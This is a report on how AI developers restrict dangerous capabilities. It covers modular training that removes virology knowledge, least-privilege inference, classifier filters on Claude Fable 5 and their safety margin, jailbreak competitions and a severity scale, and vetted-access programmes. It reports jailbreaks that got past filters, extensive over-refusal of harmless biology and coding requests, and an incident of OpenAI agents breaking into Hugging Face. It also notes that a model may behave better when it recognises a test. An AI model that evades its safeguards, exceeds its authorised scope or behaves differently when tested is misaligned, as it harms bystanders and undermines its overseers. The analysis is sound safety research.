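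During training, the label on each batch of text determines which parts of the model learn from it. The core and the virology module both process batches of virology papers. Training always adjusts the module on these batches, but adjusts the core only some of the time (half the time in the researchers' test on real subjects). On ordinary text, training always adjusts the core. In about a fifth of ordinary batches, a randomly chosen module is also on, so that the core learns to work whether or not modules are active. After training, the operator can switch off the virology module for most users, or delete it before publishing the parameters.

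To measure how much a model has lost, Roland and colleagues use a compute ratio. They first train an ordinary model on all the data and record how its loss on each subject falls. They fit a curve to the results,

*L*(*s*) = *A*(*s* + *s*₀)^(−*α*)

where *s* is the number of training steps and *A*, *s*₀ and *α* are constants for that subject. They then use the curve in reverse, to find the step at which the ordinary model reached a given loss:

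compute ratio = (step matching the restricted model's loss) ÷ (step matching the ordinary model's final loss)

A ratio of 1 means the restricted model is as good at the subject as the fully trained ordinary model. Ideally the ratio would be at least 1 for permitted subjects and 0 for forbidden ones.

The researchers first tried GRAM on two million computer-written children's stories, sorted by topic. They gave modules to four of the 48 topics and compared GRAM with models trained separately on filtered data. They also tested an unlearning method that trains a finished model to assign about equal probability to every possible next word in the forbidden stories. The table shows the average compute ratios.

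| Method | Ordinary topics | Retained topics | Forgotten topics | Forgotten topics after further training on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The differences between GRAM and filtering are small enough to be due to chance. On stories about a deadline, one of the forgotten topics, the GRAM model without its deadline module was as good as the ordinary model was after 61% of its training steps. With filtering, the figure was 65%.

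Calling the topic "removed" is therefore misleading. If *α* were 0.1 and *s*₀ were zero, a ratio of 0.61 would mean a loss only about 5 percent higher than the ordinary model's, because 0.61^(−0.1) is about 1.05. The model had already learned most of what it needed from the other stories. The researchers prompted a model with a story about a boy who hears a whirring sound before dawn. With the alien module on, the boy found a small alien in the yard. With the module off, he saw tiny robots working in the fields. The story was still fluent, and the robots were also a science fiction element.

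The researchers can also adjust how often stories on the module topics change the core. When these stories never changed the core, the retained topics averaged 0.88 and the forgotten ones 0.69. When they always did, the averages rose to 1.04 and 0.89. Sharing more knowledge with the core helped the model learn the permitted topics better, but the model also kept more of the forbidden ones, which again shows that the skills overlap.

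### Virology, hacking and nuclear physics

Roland and colleagues next trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, program code and general scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again came close to filtering, both in the capabilities the model kept and in those it lost, and took a fifth as much training. The unlearning method lowered performance on the forbidden subjects, but further training mostly reversed this.

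Operators could also turn on several modules together without reducing the model's performance on the retained subjects. Four modules that can each be on or off give 2⁴, or 16, versions of the model. The main alternative, small add-ons trained separately after the core, generally did worse when the researchers switched on more than one.

The researchers repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, performance on the forbidden subjects fell further behind the ordinary model's, while performance on the permitted ones stayed close to it. Roland and colleagues think this is because a small model's progress on any subject comes mostly from learning general language, which it can get from other text. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its later progress comes from material specific to the subject. The trend is encouraging,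 but they did only one run at each of the two largest sizes. GRAM's result for retained virology was also unusually high at 5 billion parameters, which they attribute to a change in how they trained that model.

The cybersecurity test is weaker evidence about hacking than its name suggests. The special data were academic papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, and the researchers measured how well the model predicted such papers. The core still learned from 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary program code. If the ability to find flaws can develop from general coding skill, as Anthropic says it did in Mythos Preview, switching off a module trained on security papers might leave much of that ability in place.

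Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate a dangerous capability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily. They haven't tested GRAM on models as large as the leading ones, or checked whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They expect that building GRAM into a commercial model would take a lot of work, and that developers might prefer to avoid the added complexity.

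### Giving each request only what it needs

GRAM divides a model by subject. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) propose limiting how much of its internal calculation a model can use for each request. They base this on the principle of least privilege in computer security, under which a program gets only the access it needs for its task.

In their design, a monitor examines the request and any other available information, such as the user's role. A second component uses this to choose a privilege level, *g*, and a third enforces it inside the model. The third component works by replacing large tables of parameters with ordered sums of simpler pieces:

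*W*(*g*) = *b*₁*a*₁ + *b*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*_g*a*_g

Each *b* is a column of numbers and each *a* is a row. At a low privilege level, the model uses only the first few pieces. Each higher level adds more pieces and keeps the earlier ones, so the model can do everything it could do at the level below. The researchers retrain the model at full privilege and at randomly chosen lower levels, so that it still works when they reduce *g*.

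A developer can add privilege levels to an existing model and change the level for each request, whereas GRAM has to be part of the original training. Rauba and colleagues report that they could suppress chosen capabilities with limited damage to other capabilities. But a privilege level doesn't naturally correspond to a subject. A vaccine researcher with a hard question might need a high level, which could also make unrelated dangerous skills available.

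The method also relies on the monitor to judge what each request needs, and a user can disguise a request. If the monitor is too cautious, the user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal, and may not realise why. The restriction is of little use once a model's parameters are public, because anyone who has them all can set the level to its maximum.

### Could a model work out what was removed?

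Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, withheld the training signal for particular skills to test whether general learning could make up for its absence. Their models covered chess, the board game Othello, written codes for molecules, patterns of brackets and web text. One chess model was never explicitly trained to respond to check, yet it ranked the legal replies almost as well as a model that was.

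The researchers then trained their models on the withheld material. The models learned the missing skill from a small fraction of the data that an untrained model would need, and this fraction shrank as their general training progressed. They took much longer to learn an unrelated rule of equal difficulty, so they weren't quick at learning everything. A model with 7 billion parameters learned a withheld programming language in the same way. Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering delays a capability, and that learning it later takes less data as models improve.

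This is compatible with the finding that filtering works better in larger models. Roland and colleagues compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, while Marosi and Antal measure how much data the filtered model needs to catch up. Similarly, a student who skips a chemistry course may fall further behind classmates who go on to specialise in it, but after ten years of related study she might need only a short textbook to catch up.

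A restriction probably lasts better when the model can't work out the missing knowledge from what it still knows. A model that has learned the rest of chess can work out how to reply to check, because the right reply follows from how the pieces move. The mutations that appeared in a particular ferret experiment don't follow from general biology in the same way, and somebody had to do the experiment to find them. O'Brien and colleagues succeeded with facts of this second kind.

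Finding software flaws looks more like chess, because a program's flaws follow from its code and the rules of the programming language, and a capable model can read both. Removal therefore seems more promising for some biological knowledge than for hacking, although models with better scientific reasoning might eventually reconstruct parts of the biology too.

### What someone has to name in advance

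To filter data, a developer must recognise the dangerous text before training, and correcting a mistake can mean training the model again. GRAM also needs labels before or during training, but it lets the developer decide later who may use the model's knowledge of each subject. A developer can use unlearning after tests have revealed a danger, but needs examples of the dangerous material and preferably of the harmless material closest to it. A least-privilege system needs examples too, because its operator must find out which settings suppress which capabilities.

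A developer also has to decide how broad each label should be. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which describes a forerunner of GRAM, compares a filter that removes only Wikipedia articles classified as biology with one that also removes those classified as medicine, chemistry or earth science. The broader filter catches biology that appears in a medical article, but it also discards everything else in the article. A developer can measure both effects, but still has to judge how much medical knowledge to give up to remove a little more biology.

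GRAM can still work when some labels are missing. Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half of the training data for a model with 400 million parameters. With filtering, the unlabelled dangerous documents went into training as ordinary text, and the model's compute ratio on the forbidden subjects was 0.85. With GRAM, it was only 0.60. On ordinary text, the ratio was 0.96 with GRAM and 0.99 with filtering.

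GRAM trains the core and all the modules together on unlabelled batches. The researchers think that once the labelled papers have made a module specialise in virology, similar unlabelled papers mostly change that module instead of the core. *Beyond Data Filtering* reports direct evidence of this in the earlier method, where unlabelled examples of the forbidden material mainly changed the parameters set aside for it.

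A module that absorbs dangerous material even when it is unlabelled would be an advantage, because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly. But Roland and colleagues hid labels from data that otherwise resembled the labelled half. The documents that a real classifier misses will often be unusual, such as a laboratory method described in slang or a dangerous idea in an otherwise harmless paper, and a module may absorb them less well.

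GRAM's tolerance for missing labels also depends on having a module for the subject. If nobody has anticipated a danger, there are no labelled examples to start the specialisation, and the capability spreads through the core like any other.

A developer could reverse the approach and train only on approved subjects, which would keep out unknown dangers by default. That would suit a model with a narrow task, but the developer would need some idea of what a model could learn from a subject before approving it. A reviewer might approve a collection of ordinary computer code without realizing that a model could learn from it how to find flaws in code.

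## How well can filters separate permitted from forbidden requests?

A developer that can't cleanly remove a dangerous capability can leave it in the model and block the requests that would use it. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one set of parameters under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations with some of its safeguards lifted, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with extra filters on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's test on part of the Firefox browser, the unfiltered model produced a full working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts. Fable 5 has the same parameters, so only its safeguards keep the public from getting such exploits.

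### What happens to a request

Suppose someone asks Fable 5 to turn a known browser flaw into a working attack. A probe of the model's activations, which takes little compute, screens every conversation. If the probe flags this one, a separate language model trained as a classifier examines it, and the system combines the two results to determine whether to block. Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of forbidden exchanges, then added attacks that its automated testers had generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps, because it thinks such tasks make widespread abuse possible.

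When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, and a notice tells the user which model replied. If a customer's program sends the request directly to Fable 5, it gets a refusal by default, with a category for the reason, but the customer can choose to have blocked requests handed over automatically. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

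Anthropic also trained the model to decline dangerous requests, so it may still refuse a request that the classifiers miss. A model trained this way can be good at taking the whole conversation into account. In one test, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time and presented each as a separate technical question. The model declined the later requests because of what the earlier ones had already produced. Anthropic also keeps most traffic for 30 days to look for misuse spread over many requests.

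Handing a request over to Opus 4.8 makes a mistaken block less harmful, because the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. But it withholds only the help that Mythos 5 can give beyond what Opus 4.8 can, and that varies a lot by task. On the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 produced a full exploit in 8.8 percent of attempts, compared with 88.4 percent for the unfiltered Mythos 5. On a test of reproducing known flaws from a short description, Opus 4.8 scored 78.1 percent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent. An attacker whose requests are handed over therefore loses most of the help with writing exploits but very little of the help with reproducing flaws, unless Opus 4.8's own, weaker filters block the requests.

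The difference also changes over time. Anthropic hands requests to its most recent Opus model, which by August was Claude Opus 5. Even if the filters stay the same, each new Opus model could loosen the restriction on Fable 5 unless Anthropic also strengthens the safeguards on Opus.

When nobody tried to evade them, the cybersecurity filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts at a set of exploit-writing tasks. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the model had often worked on the task for a while by then.

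### A restriction that users could not see

At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. This figure measures how often people notice the filters, but not how many of the blocked requests were harmless. The rate also varied widely between users. Someone planning holidays with Fable 5 might never trigger a filter, while a biologist at that time would have triggered one nearly every day.

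One of the safeguards was meant to keep Fable 5 from helping other companies build leading AI models, since those companies might not have safeguards as good as Anthropic's. According to the original system card, quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), it would make Fable 5 less effective without telling users or handing their requests to another model. For example, it could alter the user's prompt or the model's activations. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

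Many users objected, and Anthropic gave up the secrecy two days after the launch. Willison recorded that the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said these requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8. He welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

An advantage of a hidden restriction is that people trying to get around it can't easily tell whether they have succeeded. But honest users can't tell when it has affected them. If a researcher's program performs badly, she may conclude that her idea was wrong when the system had weakened the model's help. She can't report a mistake she doesn't know about, so Anthropic would lose the complaints it needs to correct the filter. Even if the restriction affected only a few users, everyone else would have reason to doubt their own results.

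### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Filters miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones (false positives). Reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other, unless the developer builds a better filter.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company made this choice. Requests range from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. If Anthropic blocked only those that look suspicious, the classifier would misclassify some harmful requests and let them through. Anthropic therefore also blocks a band of requests that it believes are probably fine. It calls this band the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

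The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary gets answers only to requests that were probably harmless.

In June, Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating a flaw. Their report led to an export-control order that took the model offline until July. According to Anthropic, the researchers had only reached into the safety margin, and every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still retrained the classifier, and the new version blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic's tests were right, the change interrupts programmers more often to block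 output they could get from other models.

After the model returned, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
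| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, installing security updates, studying for a security certificate | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The boundary between the two middle categories depends on what other models can do. To apply it strictly, a filter would have to recognise how hard a flaw is to find, and Anthropic would have to keep checking which flaws its competitors' models can find. A request could move from high-risk to low-risk if another company released a better model.

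Anthropic relaxed this rule in September. Fable 5.1, the next version, may look for flaws in source code but may not write exploits for them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the new cybersecurity safeguards block 60 percent fewer harmless requests, partly because of this change. Because some of the improvement came from permitting more kinds of requests, the figure doesn't show how much better the classifier had become at telling permitted requests from forbidden ones.

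Anthropic widened the safety margin again because it judged Fable 5.1 more capable in cybersecurity than its predecessor. A wider margin normally causes more false positives, but the newly permitted work and an improved classifier evidently outweighed that effect. The filters still triggered more often than those on Opus 5.

### The biology filters

At launch, Fable 5's filters blocked almost all biology queries, including questions about symptoms and school biology. Anthropic argues in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

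The company also explains why precision is hard in biology. Making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. A request to isolate toxic components from venom could therefore come from a drug developer or a poisoner, and the technical steps might look much the same.

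In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should block and described the harmless uses in detail. It asked experts for comments, produced new training examples from the rules, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier diverted about 85 percent fewer biology requests from Fable 5 to a weaker model.

Patients asking about laboratory results and doctors asking about treatment benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic admitted that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but a measured rate of missed requests would be more informative.

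### When nearly every request is harmless

If harmful requests are rare enough, most of the requests that even a very accurate filter blocks will be harmless. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful, and a filter catches 99 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. The filter would block 99 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones.

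| | Blocked | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 99 | 1 |
| 9,999,900 harmless requests | 99,999 | 9,899,901 |

The filter blocks about 100,000 harmless requests to stop 99 harmful ones, so only about one blocked request in a thousand is harmful. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, because the result depends so heavily on how common the harmful requests were to begin with. In general,

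share of blocked requests that are harmful = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

where *b* is the share of all requests that are harmful, *t* is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and *f* is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags.

Catching the last harmful request would hardly change the share of blocked requests that are harmful, but lowering the false positive rate, *f*, would raise it a lot. With 85 percent fewer false positives, the filter would block about 15,000 harmless requests, and about one in 150 blocked requests would be harmful. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless requests.

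Using two filters in sequence, as Anthropic does, can lower *f*. Suppose that, out of 10 million requests, a probe wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless ones, or about 200,000, and a slower classifier then clears 95 percent of those. About 10,000 harmless requests remain blocked, and the slower classifier processes only about 200,000 requests instead of all 10 million. But a harmful request can now escape at either stage. If each stage catches 99 percent of the harmful requests that reach it, the two together catch about 98 percent.

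Whether 100,000 mistaken blocks are too many depends on the stakes. With the first filter, blocking is worthwhile if answering one harmful request does more than about 1,010 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. That is easily plausible for a request that would help someone make a pandemic virus, but much less so for a request to scan a website. If handing a request to a weaker model causes only a tenth of the loss that a refusal would, the threshold falls to about 101. This is the best argument for Anthropic's design, as long as the weaker model's answer does little to help an attacker.

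The calculation also shows why a developer shouldn't treat one blocked request as evidence against a user. If the developer closed an account after every block, nearly everyone it excluded would be innocent. A pattern of blocks is more informative, as Anderljung and Hazell suggested. Someone who made 100 attempts, each with an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, but the developer would also have about 99 blocked requests to notice.

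Nobody knows how many requests are harmful, partly because a developer can't count the ones its filters miss. But if harmful sessions are anywhere near as rare as in this example, almost all the sessions behind Anthropic's 5 percent figure came from people with ordinary purposes. A commentary on the system card, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that Anthropic should therefore reduce the rate to 1 percent and then 0.1 percent. It accepts that the problem is hard, and that missing a dangerous request is worse than blocking a harmless one.

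Published false-positive rates can be far lower than this, depending on which harmless requests the testers choose. When Anthropic gave Fable 5 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects in seven languages, the model declined 0.01 percent of them without the standard instructions used in Anthropic's app, and 0.49 percent with them. Those prompts covered 16 policy areas, most of them probably unrelated to the subjects the new filters target, and Anthropic presumably didn't count an answer from Opus 4.8 as a refusal. Saebo and colleagues used safe requests that closely resembled dangerous ones and found far higher refusal rates in other models.

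### Judging the topic or the content

A developer can block a whole topic, as Anthropic first did with biology, or try to judge what each request would achieve. Blocking by topic takes less understanding, because recognising a question about viruses is much easier than deciding whether the answer would help someone spread one. But everyone who works on the topic then loses the model's help.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, argue that topic bans work badly in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders use the same techniques. They also distrust what users say about their purpose. They gave three leading models two requests to collect files likely to contain passwords and then delete the records of having done so. All three models refused the request with an openly malicious introduction and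 complied with the other, which would have done just as much damage.

The researchers, most of them at the security company Irregular, propose grading the technical content of a request on five properties:

- **Offensive action contribution** is how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying.
- **Offensive risk** is how much harm that attack could do, including how far it could spread and whether anyone could reverse it.
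- **Technical complexity** is how much expertise the answer would take, from that of a beginner to that of someone with more than ten years' experience.
- **Defensive benefit** is how much the answer could improve someone's security.
- **Expected frequency** is how often legitimate users make such a request.

For example, the contribution to an attack rises as a user asks for more work on the same private program code:

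| Request | Contribution to an attack |
|---|---|
| Find syntax errors and unused components | None or almost none |
| Find common security flaws | Minimal |
| Find the flaws and write an exploit for any that turn up | Meaningful |
| Do all of this, then find vulnerable targets and attack them | Full or nearly full |

A filter that looked only for the topic of security flaws, or only for words such as "scan", would treat the last three alike.

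The other properties can distinguish between requests that cover the same share of the work. Linder and colleagues compare two requests to make a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a certain kind of network device. Both requests fall into the same class under three standard descriptions of how attacks proceed. But administrators often need to do this on Windows, the technique is simple, and antivirus software would probably notice a malicious program. On the network device, the request is rarer, the technique requires an expert, and a malicious program is harder to detect. A developer could reasonably allow the Windows request and block the other.

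The framework doesn't set the boundary between permitted and forbidden requests, and the researchers show how much the result depends on where it is set. Under their strictest example policy, a model complies only if the risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. It would refuse to review a company's internet address settings and suggest better protection, because experts rated the risk as medium, even though they thought the answer would contribute almost nothing to an attack. Two looser policies allow that request. The loosest also allows a request to switch off alarms for data transfers to chosen addresses outside business hours, which most companies would want someone to question.

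A developer would still have to turn these grades into a working filter. Linder and colleagues had experts grade requests by hand, and the experts sometimes disagreed, for instance about whether one way of extracting stored password data requires the skill of an apprentice or a practitioner. Ratings for expected frequency varied with each expert's career, so the researchers suggest using data on real requests instead. They present the framework as organised expert judgement, and have not shown that a classifier trained on it would make fewer mistakes than Anthropic's.

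It also grades one request at a time, so it can miss an attack split into many small jobs. The researchers say developers would also need to watch whole sequences of requests. There is some evidence that this is possible. The testing company 10a Labs found that Fable 5's classifiers reacted to the overall pattern of an operation once enough of its pieces had appeared together.

In cybersecurity, judging the content of each request seems clearly better than blocking whole fields, because experts can say fairly well what a given piece of code would do. Anthropic's four categories already work partly this way. The case is weaker for advanced biology, where a mistake could kill far more people and even specialists may not know what an experiment will produce. Blocking a few whole fields of biology, such as virology, is crude but defensible while a company has nothing better, provided it keeps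 narrowing those fields as it learns more.

No filter can sort every request correctly from its text alone, because a hired security tester and an attacker may ask for the same exploit in the same words. Anthropic acknowledges this about its high-risk category and responds by finding out who is asking.

### How hard are the filters to break?

The researchers who tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards distinguished jailbreaks that unlock one task from universal jailbreaks, which unlock most or all blocked tasks. A universal jailbreak is far more dangerous because an attacker doesn't need to defeat the safeguards again for each new task.

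Anthropic built an automated attacker from an older model and gave it up to 400 turns to get help with short hacking tasks. It completed 73 percent of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and 57 percent with Opus 4.8, but only 5 percent with Fable 5. The tasks were easy enough for all these models, so the filters and refusals account for most of the difference.

In a public competition with prizes, people made about 100,000 attempts in roughly 1,000 hours to jailbreak Opus 4.8, which had safeguards similar to Fable 5's. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, and no universal ones. In a private competition on Fable 5 itself, all 2,000 attempts failed. Participants in these competitions couldn't automate their attacks on a large scale or go back a step after being blocked, as a real attacker might.

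Another outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5, and the model complied with none of the harmful requests. The AI Security Institute, whose staff develop new jailbreaks, found one within a few hours that worked for single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, though not to finish long tasks reliably. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

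Anthropic expects the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but doesn't claim that they are unbreakable. It hopes to find and repair serious weaknesses before criminals use them. Several days of expert work is a real obstacle for most criminals, but a small one for a government or a group that expects to earn millions from the attack.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

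If no filter is perfect, developers and officials need some way to tell a minor failure from an emergency. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this question after the June order, since it regarded the jailbreak behind the order as minor. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale. Anthropic proposed four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including weaker AI models.
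- **Breadth** is how many different attacks the same technique helps with.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

In the draft that Anthropic published next, assessors score a jailbreak on each criterion and add up the scores to place it on a scale from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessment stops and the jailbreak stays at level 0, however widely it works. Assessors can raise the final level, for example when a narrow jailbreak has revealed one very dangerous flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it.

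Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

It is sensible to compare what a jailbreak provides with what existing tools provide, because blocking something that anyone can get elsewhere protects nobody. But if every company compares its failures with what its competitors already allow, the standard can gradually weaken. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline is meant to prevent this.

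The scale also depends on someone knowing what a jailbroken model could do that other tools can't. Anthropic could check this in June because the Amazon researchers had produced a short list of flaws, and its staff could give other models the same task. A broad jailbreak would have no such list, so assessors would have to estimate the added capability using the same incomplete tests that developers use to set the restriction.

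## Who is given the restricted capabilities, and how are they vetted?

Filters can't always distinguish a hired security tester from a criminal, so developers also vet the people who ask for access. Their trusted access programmes give approved users capabilities that are restricted for others, much as licences once let Catholic physicians read banned books. Such a programme makes sense when a developer can't make a tool safe for everyone but some people badly need it.

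### How the programmes grew in 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot programme on 5 February, around the release of a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing with a short list of partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

A week later OpenAI opened its own programme much more widely, with plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). Members of the highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses less security work than the standard model. OpenAI said it would choose members by "objective criteria" such as identity checks, so that small organisations could qualify as well as large ones. Axios'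 *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models do towards verifying who uses them.

Since then the two companies' approaches have become more similar. Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. OpenAI kept a wide lower tier but limited its strongest security models to a stricter one. It offered GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview in May. In August it named the two tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and added GPT-5.6-Cyber to Red. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that Google also has a programme, Fairwind, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the cybersecurity guardrails.

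Approval makes a large difference to what a user gets. In OpenAI's tests of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent and the standard GPT-5.6 completed 1.5 percent, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026).

Developers are using the same approach in biology. OpenAI offers its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, to vetted users, and Anthropic runs verification programmes for life-sciences and cybersecurity work. Vetting should be easier in biology in one way, because a professional virologist usually works at an institution with a safety committee and grant records, and a developer can check her stated project against them. A self-taught security researcher may have nothing similar to show. But a security tester can get written permission from a network's owner, which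 largely establishes that the work is legitimate. Nobody can give such permission for making a virus spread more easily, because the people at risk could be anywhere.

### Three levels of access

OpenAI describes its current levels in a help page, which the table summarises.

| Level | Who can have it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users | General models with the usual safeguards, for work such as reviewing code and fixing flaws |
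| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations; individuals can't apply | Fewer refusals on more general models, including Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, for work such as writing exploits and breaking into networks with permission. GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |

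Blue members get fewer refusals only on models such as GPT-6 Sol. Astra and several other recent models keep their standard safeguards for these members, though OpenAI says it is working on extending the looser treatment of Astra to them.

An individual who wants Blue must have a paid plan, pass an identity check, and use a physical security key (a small device that proves the person signing in is holding it). OpenAI then considers the applicant's intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Neither passing the identity check nor buying a contract guarantees approval.

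OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out a different process for organisations. The identity-checking company Persona first emails the organisation's contact to verify the business. OpenAI then checks whether the organisation is suitable, and decides separately on Blue and Red. Staff who use Red must sign in through their employer's central login. After approval, the extra permissions stay off until an administrator turns them on for particular users or projects.

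Members may work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't resell their access or pass it on to customers. This last rule is awkward for security consultancies, which test other people's systems for a living. OpenAI directs companies with outside customers to a separate partner programme.

### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra with extra training in security work. OpenAI rated it Critical, the highest level in its framework. It first gave the model to selected Red customers, including Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Mozilla, and planned to offer it to the other Red customers over the following weeks.

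Access conditions for GPT-6 Cyber are stricter than for earlier models. By default, an approved organisation's programs can reach it only from listed network addresses. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), OpenAI also monitors for actions the user isn't authorised to take, has added protections against stolen credentials, and blocks help with some high-risk tasks. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, adds that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a user requests high-risk behaviour.

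The performance figures are OpenAI's own. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a specified flaw in a remote target, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 percent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, scored 32.1 percent. Astra, the general model, scored 42.4 percent, only about six points below the specialised GPT-6 Cyber. Refusals widen the gap on some tasks. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports another OpenAI test in which GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent of the tasks, while Astra with Blue access refused all of them.

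OpenAI also tested whether the model stays within the scope of its task. The test was based on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and it put a vulnerable service within the model's reach that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-6 Cyber broke this rule in 0.07 percent of tests without safety instructions and in none with them. Its predecessor broke it in 5.51 percent of tests without instructions. But a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and Fouad Matin, who leads this work at OpenAI, acknowledged that this remains a concern.

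A malicious customer could misuse even a model that always kept to its scope, because the customer sets the scope. The training mainly protects bystanders from an honest tester's AI agent. Someone with a stolen account could tell the model that a hospital's network is in scope, and OpenAI would have to catch the lie through its monitoring.

### What a check can establish

A document check gives good evidence of who an applicant is, and a business check gives good evidence that a company exists. If something goes wrong, the developer can then exclude the person and give the police a name, which will probably deter some people. A stated purpose is much weaker evidence. The developer can judge whether it is plausible for this applicant, but a criminal can describe the same defensive project that an honest researcher would.

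An identity check establishes little about a user. Max Justicz, who co-founded a robotics start-up and does security work as a hobby, told Fernholz in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that he had joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. He then gave GPT-5.6 Sol some code in which he had once found a bug, and asked it for others as bad or worse. Two hours later he had found a severe flaw that could let hackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. He reported it to the maintainers, who fixed it. A thief with a driving licence could presumably have joined the same way and kept the flaw secret. But stricter vetting might have shut out Justicz too, in which case the flaw would not have been fixed so soon.

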